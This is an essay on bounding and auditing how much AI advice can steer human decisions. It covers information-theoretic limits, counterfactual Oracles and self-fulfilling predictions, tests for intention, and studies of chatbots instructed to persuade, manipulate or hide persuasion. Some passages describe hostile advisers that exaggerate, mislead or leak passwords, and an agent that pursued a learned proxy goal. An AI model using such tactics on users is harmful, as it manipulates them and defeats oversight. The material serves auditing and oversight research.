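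The trials also have to use readers who take the answers seriously. People who know the answers are random will ignore them, and p will look close to zero. The flood office, for example, has p = 5% if it obeys random answers, but p = 0 if it ignores them and evacuates every time. If these readers later trust a real adviser, the dangerous answers on the list will do harm that the trials missed. The trials also have to use the situations the adviser will face. A list of doses that is harmless for adults may not be harmless when a parent asks about a baby.

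Calculation might replace some of the trials. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* studies how to estimate, while a system is running, an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks a given safety rule. Several hypotheses may fit the evidence but predict very different results, so the method aims for a limit that holds under the true hypothesis without having to identify it. The limit would depend on a reasonable initial set of hypotheses and a rule that describes the harm correctly.

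### Ratios, amounts and one-bit decisions

Both results bound ratios, so they leave out how much is at stake. If an event would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of it still means 8,000 expected deaths.

For gains, the ratio between the best expected result with advice and without it depends on where the analyst puts zero. Suppose a person can bet 10 on either side of a fair coin, or not bet. Without advice, her best expected gain is 0. One bit of perfect advice raises it to 10, so the ratio is undefined. The theorem doesn't apply because a lost bet is a negative gain. Adding 10 to every outcome fixes this, and the gain then goes from 10 to 20, exactly the factor of two that one bit allows. Adding 1,000 to every outcome makes it go from 1,000 to 1,010. The advice is worth 10 in each case, but the theorem limits the total gain to 20 with the first shift and 2,000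 with the second.

Limiting an AI to a short list of answers doesn't protect against harm when one of the ordinary answers is itself dangerous. Suppose a regulator asks an AI whether to approve a vaccine for 50 million people and always follows its one-word answer, "approve" or "reject". If 30% of the vaccines that companies submit are harmful, answering at random would lead to approving a harmful one 15% of the time. The M-times-p bound for a hostile AI is then 2 × 15% = 30%, and an AI that answers "approve" for every harmful vaccine reaches it, even though each answer carries only one bit.

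## What the theory of control says about advice

The bounds on short answers limit the probability of a bad event or the size of a gain. Control theory gives a limit on how much an answer can help someone narrow the range of states a system ends up in.

### Ashby's law

Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), described the law of requisite variety in 1956. Under this law, the more kinds of disturbance a system faces, the more kinds of response its regulator needs to keep the result steady. Suppose a greenhouse faces 16 kinds of weather, and under any one vent setting each kind produces a different temperature. A gardener needs at least 16 settings to get the same temperature every day. If she has only four, the 16 kinds of weather will still produce at least four different temperatures.

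Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, which can be measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the results. K is buffering, the variety removed without any response, for instance by the greenhouse's thick walls. If the walls remove 1 bit, the gardener with four settings is left with at least 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or two temperatures.

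A regulator doesn't need as much variety as its surroundings. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. People often quote the law without K, which wrongly implies that a regulator must have at least as much variety as its surroundings.

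Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law a limited tautology that may lead designers of controllers to miss options. He has a point, because the law is only a count of possibilities, but the count is still useful where the law's conditions hold. If the gardener has all 16 settings but acts only on an AI's reply of "open" or "close", she uses two of them, and at least eight temperatures remain possible.

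Ashby found the law before he realised that it was related to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. He set out the connection in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958). Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version in which the available information limits how well anyone can select the appropriate response.

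### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turned this idea into a theorem in 2000. They compare a blind controller, which acts without observing the system, with a sighted one, whose action can depend on the system's state. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. The theorem is:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I

ΔH is the entropy of the system's state before the action minus its entropy afterwards. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any blind action could achieve. I is the mutual information between the starting state and the controller's action. Each bit a controller learns about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty about where the system ends up.

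Their simplest example is a system with two states, such as a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can flip the state or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. A controller that sees the lamp can always leave it off by flipping it only when it is on. It uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, which is exactly the limit. If the controller also had a button that turned the lamp off whatever its state, it could remove the same bit of entropy without looking.

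Not all information is useful in this way. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the lamp's controller a sensor that is sometimes wrong. If the error rate is 10% and the lamp starts on half the time, the sensor provides 0.53 bits and the controller removes the same amount of uncertainty about the lamp's state. If the lamp starts on only 10% of the time, the sensor still provides 0.21 bits, but obeying it leaves the lamp on 10% of the time, the same as doing nothing.

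The proof has four steps:

1. Take all the occasions on which the controller chooses a particular action. On those occasions it does the same thing whatever the state, so it works like a blind controller that starts from a narrower range of states.
2. On those occasions the action can therefore remove at most ΔH_blind from the uncertainty that was left once the action was known.
3. This is true of every action, so it is true on average.
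4. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result. Knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the starting state by I on average, so the total reduction is at most ΔH_blind + I.

The first step explains why ΔH_blind has to be the best blind result from any starting range of states, not only from the one the controller actually faces. Suppose a machine has 32 settings. Entering the current setting resets the machine to zero, and any other entry sends it to one of the 31 non-zero settings at random. The operator knows that the current setting is one of two, each equally likely, so she starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If she guesses, her uncertainty rises to about 3.5 bits. If an AI tells her which of the two it is, her uncertainty falls to zero, so one bit of advice makes a difference of about 3.5 bits compared with guessing. The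 theorem still holds because its benchmark is a blind operator in the best possible starting position, whose uncertainty does not change, and the reduction from 1 bit to zero is exactly 1 bit better than that.

### A system that needs information at every step

Some systems become less predictable if nobody acts on them. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a formula that calculates each value of a quantity from the one before:

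next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is between 0 and 1, and r is a number that the controller can adjust slightly. For many values of r between about 3.6 and 4, the map is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting values grow quickly. Each step stretches a small interval containing x by an average factor of 2^λ, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent.

A blind controller can only choose the r that stretches the interval least. A controller that can observe can cut the interval into *a* equal pieces, see which piece x is in, and adjust r so that this piece lands on the target. The piece is stretched by a factor of 2^λ, so the final interval is 2^λ / *a* times as wide as the original. To keep the uncertainty from growing, *a* must be at least 2^λ, so the controller needs at least λ bits at every step.

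Touchette and Lloyd simulated this for four target values. Their figures, converted into bits, are:

| Target value of x | r | Stretch per step | Minimum bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7218 | 3.5950 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.7284 | 3.6825 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.7356 | 3.7825 | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| 0.7455 | 3.9290 | 1.73 | 0.79 |

Keeping x within an interval 0.01 wide around the third target requires a sensor that locates x to within about 0.0066. In about 10,000 simulated runs, the controlled interval was never narrower than the theorem allows, and it was close to that minimum when the sensor rounded its readings. In one run, the instability returned as soon as the control was switched off.

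An adviser to someone managing such a system has to keep giving answers. If uncertainty about a market grew by 0.59 bits a day, a weekly answer would need to carry at least 4.1 bits to undo a week's growth, and the range of possible states would grow about 17-fold between answers.

The simulated controllers did noticeably worse than the limit when the sensor had random errors. Touchette and Lloyd found the same problem in a simpler controller that corrects by the full amount of each reading. Suppose a ship is typically 10 km off course, and an AI's estimate of the error is also typically wrong by 10 km. If the captain corrects by the full estimate, the ship is still typically 10 km off course. If she corrects by half of it, the error falls to about 7 km, which is the best possible result for the half bit of information in the estimate (assuming that both errors follow a bell curve). A person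 who only partly follows uncertain advice may therefore make better use of it than one who follows it fully.

### From controllers to advisers

When an AI advises a person, the observing and the acting are separate. The AI observes the system and sends one of 2^k answers, so the answer carries at most k bits, and the person acts on it. If the answer is her only source of information about the system's state, her action can't contain more information about that state than the answer did. The theorem then becomes:

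ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + k

Suppose a dial is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 positions. A technician can turn it by any number of clicks but can't see it. Without advice, she can't reduce the 10 bits of uncertainty about where it ends up. If an AI can send her 3 bits, at least 7 bits will remain. The AI can reach this minimum by telling her which eighth of the dial the current position is in, because she can then turn it so that it always ends up among the same 128 positions.

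The assumption that she has no other source is a strong one. Suppose she also has a gauge that shows the dial's position in one of two codes, and she doesn't know which. The gauge narrows 1,024 positions to two, so it provides 9 bits. If she always assumes the first code, she is wrong half the time, and then the dial could end up almost anywhere. This leaves about 6 bits of uncertainty about its final position. A one-bit answer from the AI that names the right code removes all 6. This is consistent with the theorem because she now has 9 + 1 = 10 bits of information in total, but the k-bit limit applied to the AI's answer alone would have badly understated its possible effect.

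The blind benchmark assumes that the person picks the best blind action, but real people may not know what that action is. If the dial has a reset button that the technician has never noticed, an AI limited to two prewritten replies could tell her to press it, removing all 10 bits. Under the theorem, this is a blind reduction, since pressing the button requires no information about the dial. But for an auditor who wants to know how much the AI changed, the reply's effect was 10 bits.

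The limit also covers only a single answer and a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) explains that when a controller acts repeatedly, only new information reduces the entropy further. If the technician asks which half of the dial is right and then asks the same question again, the two one-bit answers provide only one bit in total. As in any count of bits, k includes refusals and delays.

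### What entropy leaves out

Even where all these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't limit how much harm an answer can do, because entropy measures only how predictable the outcome is. In the flood example, an honest AI leads to a 10% chance that a flood hits an empty town and a 90% chance that people stay at home and no flood comes. A hostile AI leads to a 10% chance that a flood hits a full town and a 90% chance of a needless evacuation. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, but the average cost is 0.5 million with the honest AI and 14.5 million with the hostile one.

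The theorem also puts no limit on how much an answer can increase uncertainty. If the AI advising the operator with two possible settings always names the wrong one, her uncertainty about the machine rises from 1 bit to 4.95 bits. Touchette and Lloyd say that the ability to limit entropy is necessary but not sufficient for control. They later note that a designer may sometimes want to increase entropy, for example to mix something.

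Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't fix the problem. The blind benchmark would then be the best result from any starting situation. For the flood office, that is a cost of zero, on a day when a flood is impossible and everyone stays at home. The resulting limit, that no adviser can bring the cost below zero, is true but useless.

Other measures do have useful limits, though not always of the same form. Cao and Feito describe results for flashing ratchets, which move microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. Information about the particles can increase the power output by at most an amount proportional to I, but it can increase the flow of particles by up to an amount proportional to the square root of I. A hundredth of a bit could therefore allow up to a tenth of the extra flow that a full bit allows. Anyone who assumed that influence grows in proportion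 to the number of bits would underestimate how much very short messages can do in a system like this.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

A puzzle about a password shows that, for some meanings of "control", N bits of observation can give someone more than N extra bits of control over an outcome, though the theorem may suggest otherwise.

Here the bits of control, often called bits of optimisation, measure how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal from the outcome alone. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of control. Suppose a person chooses an action bit, and the outcome is 1 if it differs from a hidden bit and 0 if they match. If the hidden bit is random and she can't see it, the outcome is random whatever she does, so she has no control. If she can see it, she can choose the outcome, so one bit of observation gives her one bit of control.

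Suppose a channel delivers a million-bit message if the sender also enters the correct 50-bit password, which is chosen at random, and delivers a zero otherwise. A guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so a sender who has to guess gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. If she observes the password first, she gets all million bits through, a gain of 20,000 bits of control for each bit observed.

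| Password bits known | Average bits delivered |
|---|---|
| 0 | about a billionth |
| 30 | about 1 |
| 40 | about 1,000 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

Each known bit doubles the chance of a correct guess, so the last bit raises that chance by about as much as all the others together. Observation multiplies control here instead of adding to it, and the factor of 2^50 is the most that the min-capacity theorem allows for a 50-bit message.

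The Touchette-Lloyd theorem still holds because it concerns how predictable the result is when one controller acts in a fixed way, not how many results the controller can choose from. A sender without the password who always sends the same message gets a zero almost every time, so the result is already almost perfectly predictable. With the password, the channel always delivers her message, so the result is only slightly more predictable and the entropy hardly changes. But the number of results she can choose from rises from effectively one to 2 to the power of a million.

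This is the more worrying kind of bit when an AI gives advice. An AI can give someone the password to a factory's control system in 50 bits, or about 11 random letters. The person then supplies the million bits of instructions herself, so limiting the AI's answers to 50 bits wouldn't limit what she could do with the system.

### Steering towards a particular goal

A 2026 extension of the theorem comes closer to what people usually mean by steering. It replaces entropy with the distance between what happens and a stated goal. The goal specifies how probable each outcome should be in each situation, and the loss is the relative entropy between the goal and the actual results, averaged over the possible situations. This is the formula for pragmatic information, with the goal's probabilities replacing those after the message and the actual probabilities replacing those before it. If the goal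 is a single outcome that has probability p of being achieved, the loss is log2(1/p). A goal can also be deliberately random. For example, a tax office may want to audit an unpredictable 5% of returns, though by the entropy measure it would do better to audit nobody.

Suppose that someone with information about the situation achieves the goal exactly. The extension implies that she must have at least as many bits of information as the loss of the best blind policy. This case has a short proof:

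1. Imagine a blind person who takes each action as often as she does overall, but at random, regardless of the situation.
2. Since she achieves the goal exactly, the blind person's loss is the relative entropy between her outcomes and the blind person's.
3. The same actions have the same effects for both people, so their outcomes can't differ by more than their actions do.
4. The average difference between their actions, measured as relative entropy, is the mutual information I. The blind person's loss is therefore at most I, and the best blind policy does at least as well.

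If she achieves the goal only most of the time, the inequality needs a correction term, which disappears when her loss is zero.

Suppose that every winter morning ice leaves one of eight channels open, each equally likely, and a ferry captain can take any channel or stay in port. The original theorem doesn't require a captain who arrives every day to have any information, because staying in port is a blind policy that also makes the result completely predictable. The extension takes arriving as the goal. The best blind policy is then to choose a channel at random, which succeeds one time in eight and has a loss of log2 8 = 3 bits. A captain who arrives every day must therefore have at least 3 bits of information, so an AI that can send only 2 bits can't guarantee her arrival.

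Unlike the original theorem, the extension uses the actual probabilities of the situations, and the best blind loss can be calculated step by step. The procedure starts with every action equally likely, raises the probability of actions that achieve the goal in situations where the current mix tends to miss it, and repeats. For the flood office, suppose the goal is to evacuate before every flood and otherwise stay. Choosing either action with equal probability has a loss of 1 bit. After one round, the office evacuates 10% of the time and the loss falls to its minimum, 0.47 bits. An adviser who makes the office right every time must therefore provide at least 0.47 bits. The procedure works only if some action can bring about each outcome the goal calls for, and the analyst has to know how each action affects the results.

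Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measure how much a successful policy reveals about its environment. They assume that every possible way for actions to change the environment is equally likely. Under this assumption, a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward provides exactly n log2 m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. In most real environments some actions are more often right than others, so a list of the best recommendations would be easier to predict and would reveal less.

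The extension limits steering towards harmful goals only when those goals are hard to reach blind. If a saboteur wants to open a safe with a million equally likely codes, the best blind loss is about 20 bits, so a 10-bit answer can't guarantee success. If he instead wants the riverside town to be full of people whenever it floods, the office only has to choose to stay every time. The best blind loss is then zero, so the AI needs no information about the river.

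## Telling steering from mere influence

Suppose a weather service forecasts heavy snow for 5 p.m. Thousands of commuters leave work early, and the motorway jams at 3. The forecast caused the jam, but engineers had tuned the model only to match measured snowfall, so the forecast did not depend on its effect on traffic. It would have been the same if the police had closed the motorway that morning and made a jam impossible.

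Now suppose a toll-road company secretly pays another weather service to send commuters onto its road early. On a snowy day, this service might publish the same forecast as the first, with the same effect. The two services' forecasts would differ only on days when an accurate forecast didn't serve the company's interest. So to tell steering from influence, an auditor has to find out what an adviser would have said in other circumstances.

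### An Oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual Oracle, the alternative to the short list of answers, so that it has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on readers. It works like this:

1. A person asks for a prediction of something measurable, such as a company's profit, and the Oracle writes its answer.
2. On a few randomly chosen occasions, a device hides the answer from everyone. This is an "erasure".
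3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the real figure and gives the Oracle a higher reward the closer its answer was.
4. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward can be −(F − o)², where F is the real figure and o is the Oracle's answer. The best answer is then the average value of F. The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it earns nothing by manipulating readers, and the average that matters is the one for a world where nobody has read the answer.

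The design works only for questions that the automated system can check. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment during erasures. The design also requires that the user not put the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure, because the best prediction for the first Oracle would then include the effect of the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ran from 25 down to 0 when nobody read a prediction. When people did read one, the profit became 70% of its undisturbed value plus 60% of the prediction. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the prediction was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not on published predictions. For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it makes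 the profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

Only one published prediction can come true. If u is the undisturbed profit and p is the prediction, p has to satisfy:

p = 0.7u + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 0.7u and p = 1.75u

For this company p is 10.5. Suppose a firm trains a second network on what happens after publication. It predicts 6 and the profit is 7.8, so next time it predicts 7.8 and the profit is 8.88. The predictions keep rising towards 10.5 and become accurate. Training rewarded only accuracy, not profit, but the network has raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual Oracle raises it by 30%. Publishing a wrong prediction of 3 would have left the profit at 6.

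An accurate prediction can also do harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that only 20% of a group of patients will survive the year. Doctors therefore spare them a gruelling treatment with which 50% would have survived, and 20% survive. The prediction is correct, but 30 in every 100 patients die who would have lived with the treatment.

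In the company example, only one prediction could come true, so an accurate network had no choice. Other questions have several accurate answers. If a widely trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail this week, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the AI predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Either prediction would be right, so which one the AI makes must depend on something other than accuracy, such as a quirk of training or a goal. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where an answer can make an unlikely possibility likely. The argument that a Scientist AI can't choose its answers, because each question has exactly one correct probability, doesn't cover such questions unless they specify who will hear the answer.

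### Three comparisons

An auditor can look for steering with three comparisons, in this order:

1. Compare the answer with no answer, or with a neutral one.
2. Change the reader's starting view, and see whether the answers change so that readers still end up in the same place.
3. Compare the same model with and without a stated goal.

The comparison with no answer measures influence. The snow forecast and the forecast that the toll-road company paid for would both show a large effect. If there is no effect, the auditor has nothing left to explain and can stop.

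Comparing a chatbot's advice to people who start with different views can reveal whether it is steering them towards one outcome. Suppose two people ask whether to buy or lease a car, one leaning towards buying and the other towards leasing. The chatbot warns the first about repair bills and congratulates the second without mentioning the mileage limit, and both end up leasing. Its arguments differed but both favoured leasing, whereas a chatbot that simply flattered people would have encouraged the first to buy.

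An honest adviser might also lead both people to lease, if leasing suits them both. The auditor should therefore change the facts as well, for instance by tripling the leasing fee. If the chatbot still leads both people to lease, the merits of leasing can't explain its answers.

Comparing versions of a model with and without a stated goal shows the goal's effect, because nothing else about the model changes. This comparison can't detect a goal the model acquired in training, because both versions would have it.

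### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using the same kind of comparison. A system intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. By this definition, the honest weather service didn't intend the traffic jam.

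Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. A woman might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to cut her tax bill, but she would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. The definition covers such cases by using the smallest set of outcomes that together would remove her reason to act.

Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the system believes and values, which is hard to find out for a real AI. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which the experimenter fixes an outcome in advance and watches whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always acts in the best way for its goal, however its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

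Researchers tested the behavioural definition of intention on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. In another test, it was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept going if he said "apple" instead.

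A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying he already knew how to make it. By the method's criterion, GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The experimenter meant to change only the outcome, but the added sentence also gave GPT-4 new information. An auditor who tells an AI adviser that "the user has already decided" faces the same problem.

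### Goal-directedness

Intention, in this sense, is either present or absent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly behaviour points towards a goal. In their main example, a mouse stands in a row of squares with cheese either to its left or to its right, and it can tell which. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decision to study and the outcome the system might be pursuing.
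2. For each level of success the system could achieve, work out the most random behaviour that achieves it.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction made by pure chance.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.) A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does any system that can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the score measures how unlikely the pattern is to arise by chance.

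A score above zero doesn't prove steering, as the snow forecast shows. Suppose it snows on 10% of days, the forecast is always right, and commuters leave early whenever it predicts snow. If the supposed goal is a correct forecast, the score is 1 bit. If the supposed goal is to keep commuters at work until 5 p.m., the score is 0.53 bits, because the forecast keeps them there on 90% of days, even though nobody tuned it with traffic in mind. The auditor therefore has to check whether a harmless goal, such as accuracy, explains the answers better.

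MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a target square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, because more behaviours would then reach it by luck. For the same reason, an adviser that leads people to something most of them would have chosen anyway gives little evidence of an aim.

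To use the measure, the auditor has to try different ways of answering and record what happens, so old transcripts aren't enough. She also has to choose the right outcome. If the system is steering toward something she hasn't recorded, the score may be misleadingly low. If she treats the text itself as the outcome, any system that always gives the same answer to the same question gets the highest possible score.

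Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these choices can't be made objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A score, they say, measures how well a formal model fits a system and can't establish that the system has the goal. They also add a second mouse to the maze, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and point out that the calculations then grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The best choices of an adviser and a suspicious reader depend on each other in a similar way. If a patient discounts everything a chatbot says about a drug, a chatbot that expects this can exaggerate to compensate.

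Identifying which outcome a system is aiming for matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher. An auditor usually suspects a particular outcome already, such as more leased cars, and needs to know whether the answers favour it more than the facts justify. She can settle that by choosing at random which outcome the system is told to favour, because a random choice doesn't depend on the merits of the outcomes.

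### An experiment with books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without regard to sponsorship would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

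Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the list. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and another had instructions to persuade people to choose them. The second experiment added a version with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one with instructions to hide the persuasion.

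Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Promoted books correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books moved up | 22.4% | 2.9% |
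| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 percentage points, and the five models didn't differ significantly from one another. Measured as pragmatic information, the instruction moved the choice by 0.37 bits compared with the neutral chatbot. The hidden version moved it by only 0.07 bits, although that figure comes from comparing two experiments run a few weeks apart. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels could be due to chance.

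Salvi and colleagues also found that the best predictors of the chatbots' success were warnings about the unsponsored books and flat descriptions of them, ahead of any form of praise for the sponsored ones. These are associations, since the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that an auditor should read what a system writes about the alternatives as closely as what it writes about the option it promotes.

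Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each version that had persuaded people. Most people who had wanted the book therefore still wanted it after the disclosure.

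The experiment is strong evidence that an instruction can make a chatbot effective at selling. It covers one cheap product and a single session, and it doesn't show whether any model has a commercial aim of its own. The neutral chatbot used the catalogue's descriptions, and there was no reason to expect the models to favour a random fifth of the books.

### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

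Persuasion can be open and honest, so a measure of steering doesn't show whether the methods were fair. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. They distinguish a model's *propensity*, how often it uses manipulative techniques, from its *efficacy*, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. The team, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

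On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their view on a public policy, on how to divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two invented food supplements to take. About a third then read cards with arguments for one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. Half of this group talked to a version instructed to use manipulative techniques, and the other half to one instructed not to deceive or invent facts. Everyone then gave a final rating and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

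Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other version. Its labels were about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

Using the techniques more than three times as often did little for the results:

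- On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four measures, and there was no significant difference between the two.
- On investments, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing views. It was no better at getting people to switch sides or to invest their own bonus.
- On supplements, the manipulative version got more people to switch sides than either the cards or the other version did. The other version strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

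Some techniques may backfire. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned other groups. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the correlations don't establish causation. Still, an auditor who ranked systems by counting manipulative phrases could easily get the order of their effects wrong.

The experiment has no version of the model without a goal, so it can't show how much Gemini 3 Pro influences people when it isn't trying to win them over. The comparison cards were one-sided, so the results show what a conversation adds to such a leaflet. The supplement cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the model's weak results on supplements. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so a result from one country may not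 hold in another.

### Should influence without an aim count for less?

The main argument for discounting mere influence is that it is likely to cost less in future than steering that has cost the same so far. Suppose each of two AIs wrongly replies "stay" before 1 flood in 10, which costs the flood office an average of 0.95 million per decision. One AI has a faulty river gauge, while someone trained the other to keep the town full of people when it floods. A new gauge fixes the first. If the office starts checking the second AI's flood predictions, that AI can mislead the office about something it doesn't check, such as when the water will arrive.

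Ward and colleagues discuss a video game where this difference became visible. In training, a coin was always at the far end of each level, and an AI player learned to go there. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and still ran to the end. Until then, a player aiming for the coin would have had the same record as one aiming for the end of the level.

There is also a moral argument for the distinction. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it disregards her ability to decide for herself. A misleading forecast made in good faith doesn't disregard that ability.

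However, harm doesn't depend on an aim. The hospital patients who died after an accurate prediction were harmed as much as if someone had planned their deaths. Criminal law often counts foreseeable side effects too. Ward and colleagues list the researcher Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent, one of which covers a person who bombs a plane for the insurance money. He doesn't want the deaths, but he is still guilty of murder. Ward and colleagues' own definition leaves such side effects out.

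A discount for unintended influence would also reward developers for not investigating how their systems affect users. A company that instructs its chatbot to sell would face the full penalty, while one that trained its chatbot on sales figures without stating a goal could claim that any influence was accidental. The second company may have more effect, since a system that shifts the choices of a whole population has what machine-learning researchers call performative power, whether or not anyone intended it.

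The arguments for discounting influence that has no aim behind it are good reasons to worry more about an adviser with an aim, but they don't reduce the effects of other advisers. An estimate of how much an adviser has changed outcomes should therefore count all its influence in full. Evidence of an aim helps predict what the adviser will do when its readers or safeguards change.

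## Measuring how far people follow the advice

An adviser changes outcomes only to the extent that people follow its advice. In the flood example, the steering range shrank in proportion to how often the office followed the AI, but that frequency was an assumption. Psychologists have measured how far people follow advice since at least the 1990s, first with human advisers and more recently with AI.

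### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of these experiments use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who has to decide.

1. She gives a first estimate of some quantity, such as the distance between two cities.
2. She sees an adviser's estimate of the same quantity.
3. She gives a final estimate, which may be the same as her first.

The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that her final estimate covers:

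W = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a shopkeeper expects to sell 100 umbrellas next month. An AI forecasts 160, and she orders 124. The weight she gives the forecast is (124 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 24 / 60 = 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had ordered 160.

The weight also shows how much of a bias in the advice carries over into the decision. If the AI biases its forecast upward by 10, to 170, and her weight stays at 0.4, she orders 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 128, which is 4 more than she would have ordered without the bias.

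An AI that knows how much weight the shopkeeper gives its advice can compensate by exaggerating. To make her order 160, it would have to forecast 250, because 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 160. But she may give an exaggerated forecast less weight. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, people estimated distances between European capitals and then saw advice that was nearer to or further from their own figure. According to a conference poster by Himmelstein (2022), they discounted advice that was too close to their first estimate or too far from it. If the shopkeeper gave a forecast of 250 a weight of only 0.2, she would order 130.

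### The average weight

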